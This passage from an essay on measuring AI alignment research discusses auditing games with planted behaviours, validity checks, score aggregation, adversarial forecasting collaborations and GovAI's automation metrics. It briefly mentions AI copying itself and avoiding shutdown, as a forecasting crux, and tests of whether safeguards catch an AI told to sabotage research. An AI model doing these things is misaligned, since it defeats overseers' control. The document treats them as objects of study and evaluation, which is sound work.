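| Auditing games | Runs in which an investigator finds a planted behaviour | Whoever plants the behaviours | Days | Learning the list of behaviours; choosing easy test models | Whether results carry over to more capable systems |
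| Expert judgement | Ratings from specialists | The panel and whoever picked it | Weeks or months | Filling the panel with allies | Any lasting difference in values |

Faster measures tend to reflect the values of fewer people. A developer can score a new sparse autoencoder within hours, but only on tests that a small team designed. Citations take years to accumulate and reflect the choices of thousands of authors.

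### One agenda, four answers

Suppose a research agenda has grown from 10 researchers to 20, and a funder has to decide whether to pay for 20 more.

| Yearly output | With 10 researchers | With 20 researchers | Returns | Forecast for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 40 |
| List items solved | 2 | 3 | 0.58 | 4.5 |
| Total value, by group one's ratings | 40 | 44 | 0.14 | 48.4 |
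| Total value, by group two's ratings | 40 | 36 | −0.15 | 32.4 |

The returns come from the formula

returns = ln(Y₂/Y₁) / ln(L₂/L₁)

where Y is output, L is the number of researchers and ln is the natural logarithm. For list items, this is ln(1.5)/ln(2), or 0.405/0.693. Returns of 1 mean that output grows in proportion to staff. Between 0 and 1, output grows more slowly than staff, and below 0 it shrinks as staff are added. The forecasts assume that another doubling would have the same effect as the last one.

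A funder who counts papers should pay for the expansion. A funder who counts solved problems from the list should hesitate, because 20 more people would solve only 1.5 more problems a year, while the original ten solved two. Starting a new agenda might be a better use of the money. By group two's ratings, the expansion would make things worse, which could happen if, say, the newcomers drew the whole agenda towards a topic that group two thinks is a distraction.

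All four figures are fragile. If the agenda had solved one more item in the second year, its returns on list items would be 1.0, and with one fewer they would be 0. The running total of solved items, which goes from 2 to 5, would give 1.32. The formula also attributes every change to staff numbers, even if better AI tools helped or the easy problems had run out.

A less obvious problem with ratings is that their totals depend on where the scale starts. Suppose each group rates every paper from 1 to 10 and adds up the ratings, so that even a worthless paper adds a point. If the groups recorded the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 9, every paper would lose one point. Group one's totals would be 30 and 24 instead of 40 and 44, and its returns would be −0.32 instead of 0.14.

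An auditing game's win rate doesn't belong in this formula, because the formula needs an amount that researchers produce each year and the win rate is a level that past work has reached. If researchers stop working, they publish no papers the next year, but their auditing tool still wins as often as it did before. The win rate also can't exceed 100%, so a tool that wins 60% of runs can't double its score however many people improve it. With twice the staff, the formula would give returns of 0.14 for a rise from 10% to 11% and for a rise from 90% to 99%, since both multiply the win rate by 1.1, even though the second rise removes nine in ten of the remaining failures.

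Using the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) would remove the ceiling, since the odds are 99 at a 99% win rate and can keep rising. But the odds would still measure the current level rather than the improvement, so the funder would do better to report separately how much the win rate rose on a fixed set of test models.

### When different methods agree

Agreement among several measures is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on why they agree. Psychologists have a standard test for this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a mix of the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Two scores can therefore correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all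 the correlations.

One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, who rated each other on traits such as courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The children seem to have rated classmates by a general impression, whatever trait they were asked about.

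Campbell and Fiske want two methods of measuring the same trait to correlate clearly above zero. That correlation should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and preferably higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should correlate with each other in the same pattern whichever method a researcher uses.

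Suppose experts rate 20 alignment research agendas on how useful they are for current models and how much understanding they provide. Someone also reads the papers that cite each agenda and counts how many use its tools and how many build on its explanations. The correlations below are invented.

| | Usefulness, from ratings | Understanding, from ratings | Usefulness, from citations |
|---|---|---|---|
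| Understanding, from ratings | 0.70 | | |
| Usefulness, from citations | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Understanding, from citations | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The two measures of usefulness have a correlation of 0.45, but ratings of understanding predict citations for usefulness almost as well, at 0.40. Most of the agreement may come from something that affects every column, such as how famous an agenda is. Useful agendas may also provide more understanding. Campbell and Fiske think that in practice researchers can perhaps hope only for evidence of some agreement specific to a trait, beyond what the methods share. Here that would be the difference between 0.45 and 0.40, which is far too small to detect with 20 agendas. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.45 alone runs from about 0.01 to 0.74.

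A simple model shows why a shared bias makes agreement weak evidence. Suppose two measures both respond to an agenda's quality and to its fame, and each has its own random noise. If these are independent and equally strong in both measures, then

correlation = (Q + F) / (Q + F + N)

where Q, F and N are the variances due to quality, fame and noise. With Q = 4, F = 0 and N = 4, the correlation is 0.5, and all of the agreement comes from quality. With Q = 1 and F = 3, the correlation is still 0.5, but three quarters of the agreement comes from fame. Adding a third measure with the same bias would produce more agreement of the same kind.

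The five measures share biases. A large agenda collects more citations in total, has more people to solve list items, and supplies more members for expert panels, so it would look good on all three counts even if its work were ordinary. Agreement between measures is more convincing when they have little in common. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two regions of one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. By that standard, when two conference committees accept the same papers, their agreement is mostly evidence of reliability.

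A measure can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of something else. In Campbell and Fiske's classic example, three parts of a 1930s test of social intelligence correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with unlike parts of a test of general mental alertness. So the test gave little reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait. Ren and colleagues found much the same problem in safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track general capability.

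Statisticians have developed more elaborate versions of the method, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these often have trouble reaching a solution and that researchers don't agree on which version to use. Alignment researchers have so few research agendas to compare that their data can probably support nothing more elaborate than the original table of correlations. They should also expect some measures to disagree. If one group values usefulness and another values understanding, good measures of the two should give different results for an agenda that provides only one of them.

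### Three ways to combine scores

A decision-maker may still want a single number, and the usual solution is a weighted index. If group one's ratings have weight w and group two's have weight 1 − w, as before, the agenda's total value changes by 8w − 4. This is zero when the weights are equal, so the index would show no change even though both groups believe there was one.

An index of different measures has the same problem and is also easier to inflate. If each of the four outputs is set to 100 in the first year, papers rise to 200, list items to 150 and group one's ratings to 110, while group two's ratings fall to 90. The average rises by 37.5% to 137.5, but would rise by about 17% without papers. A team that learned of the index could raise it most easily by publishing more.

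The funder could instead publish a separate score for each group, which preserves the disagreement and lets readers apply their own weights. But when one score goes up and another goes down, supporters and critics of the agenda will each quote the one they like, and the funder will still have to choose between them, perhaps without admitting it.

A third option is to count only what every group values, for example by giving each result the lowest rating any group gave it. In the earlier invented example of two groups rating four results, the lowest ratings in year one are 2 for the theorem and 5 for the negative result. In year two they are 3 for the SAE design and 5 for the auditing tool, so the total rises slightly, from 7 to 8. If the rule instead counts results that both groups rate at least 5, each year has one, so the count shows no progress.

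Nobody has to choose weights for this rule, and a result that does well under it has broad support. But a result that only one group believes in scores low. The theorem comes last, although it is the most valuable result on the list if group two is right about future AI. Any group can also veto a result by giving it a low rating. If a third group rated the auditing tool 1, the second year's total would fall from 8 to at most 4, and a group could use low ratings to stop a rival agenda.

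Publishing the separate scores first makes sense because the index and the lowest-rating rule are both calculated from them. A funder who uses an index should state the weights and the weight at which the conclusion would change, which for this agenda is w = 0.5. The lowest-rating rule suits money that several groups have pooled, as long as each group also has some money to spend on work the others think is worthless.

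### Turning part of a dispute into a test

Combining scores does not resolve the disagreement about which results matter. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, classifies the premises the speakers disagree about as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Some of the disagreement about alignment results may be factual or causal, and experiments can help resolve those parts. Before an experiment, each side can say which result would change its mind, and by how much.

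For example, suppose a supporter of SAEs thinks they have a 50% chance of substantially helping to make advanced AI safe, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 10%. They agree on a test with new planted behaviours, which SAEs pass if they clearly raise an auditing agent's win rate.

| | Supporter | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that SAEs pass the test | 75% | 25% | |
| Belief in SAEs now | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
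| Belief if they pass | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Belief if they fail | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Each person's numbers must be consistent, so the supporter's current belief must equal 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. An outsider who gives both predictions equal weight would put the chance of passing at 50% and expect the gap after the test to be 25 points instead of 40.

The gap shrinks because the two disagree about how likely SAEs are to pass the test. If both had given SAEs a 50% chance of passing, and each person's beliefs after a pass or a fail were still those given above, their current beliefs would have to be 40% and 15%. The gap would already be 25 points, and on average it would still be 25 points after the test. Unless some result would make the sceptic more optimistic than the supporter, a test can be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how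 likely its results are. Researchers who want to settle a dispute should therefore look for tests on which their predictions differ, even if both would find another experiment more interesting.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a larger scale in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

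Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each summarised the other's view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions about whether an event would happen by 2030, where the answer might change people's minds about the main question. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more developed questions, for which they estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened.

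About four fifths of the gap between the two groups remained at the end. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate doesn't explain much of this narrowing. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts gave the response of governments and the public to AI as the reason. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

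Rosenberg and colleagues expected the cruxes to narrow the disagreement only slightly. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place after seven years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* suggests this is because people would probably disagree less already if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement.

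The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A good alignment result might therefore reassure the worried group but hardly interest the sceptics. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which no result by 2030 is likely to change.

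Some of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, defined more broadly than existential catastrophe, over the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Learning this was useful even though nobody was persuaded, because a debate about whether AI could ever be dangerous would not have addressed the disagreement about timing.

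A debate with 22 hand-picked people can't show how alignment researchers would respond to each other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had already reported a similar lack of change in people's views after four months of discussion in a larger tournament. Results in other fields are somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% of the answers described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. In many of the complicated cases, people learned when each side's theory holds, which seems like a good outcome.

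Correct predictions may not show whom to trust on larger questions either. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the earlier tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results favoured neither side of that debate.

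Opponents may also choose a test because it is easy to agree on. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for predictions from every theory can lead to tests of peripheral points. An alignment theorist and an engineer could easily find a benchmark on which they predict different scores, then discover that neither cares much about the result.

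Even so, a prediction made in advance prevents some arguments. Marks objected to DeepMind's test of SAEs on harmful intent only after the team had published its results. If the team had agreed on a test with him first, his objection could have improved the experiment. Marks and the team might still have disagreed about how much the result mattered.

### What GovAI's metrics would add

AI systems now do some of the research, which complicates all these comparisons. If an agenda keeps its 10 researchers and doubles its papers with the help of AI agents, ln(L₂/L₁) is zero and the returns formula gives no result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics that would fill some of the gaps.

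Several of the metrics measure research inputs. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. Suppose the agenda spends $2 million a year on staff, while its computing costs rise from $0.5 million to $2 million. Its capital share rises from 20% to 50%, and its total spending rises by a factor of 1.6. If its number of papers doubles, its returns based on spending instead of headcount are ln(2)/ln(1.6), or about 1.5. Chan and colleagues caution that the capital share can also rise because of larger training runs or higher computing prices, so they would combine it with data on how companies use their computing power.

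None of the five measures directly compares safety with capabilities, so alignment research could advance on all of them and still fall behind the systems it is meant to make safe. To compare the two, Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI systems separately on safety research and capabilities research, and asking staff on different teams how much AI speeds up their work. If training teams reported a 50% gain and safety teams 10%, growth in the number of alignment papers would be less reassuring. But the staff's answers are only impressions, which the novelty of a tool can inflate.

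For a third set of measures, which concerns checking, companies would record how often AI-generated work has defects, how serious they are, how long people take to find them, and how much review the work received. These records would help distinguish an agenda that produces twice as many sound results from one that produces twice as many papers with mistakes. Companies would also test whether their safeguards catch an AI system that has been told to sabotage research. This test resembles an auditing game but takes place in a copy of the company's own working environment. Like an auditing game, it doesn't show how often AI systems would attempt sabotage without being told to.

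Chan and colleagues say the metrics are most useful together. For example, they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising. They also acknowledge that many of the metrics change only after automation has happened, and that companies would collect most of the data themselves.

The metrics wouldn't settle disagreements about value. Chan and colleagues note that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and a group that thinks an agenda is pointless won't care that the agenda's papers are free of errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also raises the problem that the proposal sets no threshold for too much risk on any metric. Someone who expects automated research to go badly would set a much lower threshold than someone who expects it to speed up safety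 work, even if both accepted the same figures.
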